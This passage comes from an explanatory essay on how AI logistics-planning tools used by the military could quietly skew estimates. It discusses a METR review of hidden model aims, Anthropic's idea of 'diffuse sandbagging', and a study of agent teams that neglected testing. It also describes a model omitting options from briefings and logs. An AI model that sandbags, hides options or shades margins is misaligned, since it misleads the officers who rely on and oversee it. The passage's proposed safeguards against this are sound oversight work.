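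The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the models itself for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR did not change its conclusions.

The review supports the claim that developers cannot yet prove their models free of hidden aims, but it is not evidence that any model has such aims. It concerns catastrophes rather than supply plans, and it covers only Anthropic's models, while the Pentagon's Agent Designer runs on Google's Gemini. METR's main reason for reassurance, the models' limited abilities, may apply less well to logistics, because picking the cautious end of a range takes much less skill than causing a catastrophe undetected. That reason will also weaken as models improve.

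"Diffuse sandbagging", Anthropic's term for deliberate underperformance spread thinly over many tasks, is a closer match to a shaded margin. The company treats it as a separate threat and argues that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from it. A staff could lose a good option through much less underperformance than it would take to cause a catastrophe.

### Teams of AI agents

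An estimate may also come from several agents, with one calculating fuel, another trucks and a third the route. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient.

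Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

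The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they noticed. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams, but for much less of the gap in the news task.

The agents had no hostile or conflicting goals, so the experiment is evidence of neglect rather than steering. Neglect alone could still produce a bad logistics estimate. A fuel agent and a truck agent might each do its part correctly while neither checks whether the trucks can carry the fuel. But the study did not include a logistics task, used only Anthropic's models, and gave the agents goals they could not meet together. The study is a reason to test planning tools as complete teams, but it does not show how often they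 would fail.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification. The specification alone seemed to make agents more cautious without making them test more. A logistics staff that only told its tool to be careful might likewise get larger margins and more false limits.

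### Discarded options, stated assumptions and second estimates

A log of discarded options would record every plan that the tool or the staff dropped, which test it failed, by how much, and under what assumptions. Ordinary software rather than the AI model should keep the log, because a model that leaves an option out of the briefing could also leave it out of the log. Even a complete log would omit options that nobody proposed, so officers should sketch a few of their own before they read the tool's list.

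Before each decision, reviewers could rework the plans that failed by the smallest margins. To look for bias over time, they could also rework a random sample, which must include plans that passed. Rejected plans will contain more pessimistic errors than optimistic ones even if the tool is unbiased, because pessimistic errors make rejection more likely. Suppose reviewers reworked 40 plans drawn from both groups and found the tool too cautious on 30 or more. If errors were equally likely in either direction, that would happen by chance in about one in 900 samples. Such a result would show that the tool is biased, but not why.

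Stating the assumptions helps most when the staff requires the tool to use the same value for any input that two options share. In the example of the two roads, the trucks and crews are the same, so the staff could fix them at 85 percent and 19 hours. The tool could then skew the estimate only through the length of the round trip. Even if it assumed 10 hours for both roads, the worst case for the coast and the best for inland, each would deliver 1,938 tons and pass, so the commander would still see the coast road.

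The staff can also test an explanation by changing the assumption it cites. If the explanation cites salt air but the estimate stays the same without it, salt air was not the reason. Most readers would not get through a list of 200 assumptions, so the tool should start with the ones that could change the result, using shadow prices where the method provides them.

A second estimate is the strongest of the three safeguards if whoever makes it has not seen the first. Running the same model twice is a weak check because both runs share whatever the model learned in training. The Army could run a better check at Fort Hood in Texas, where III Armored Corps and the 1st Cavalry Division are trying rival products, Navigator and TyrOS. It could give both products the same exercise and have officers investigate every option that only one of them rejects. The officers would still need to count the trucks,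 since both products may rely on the same Army records.
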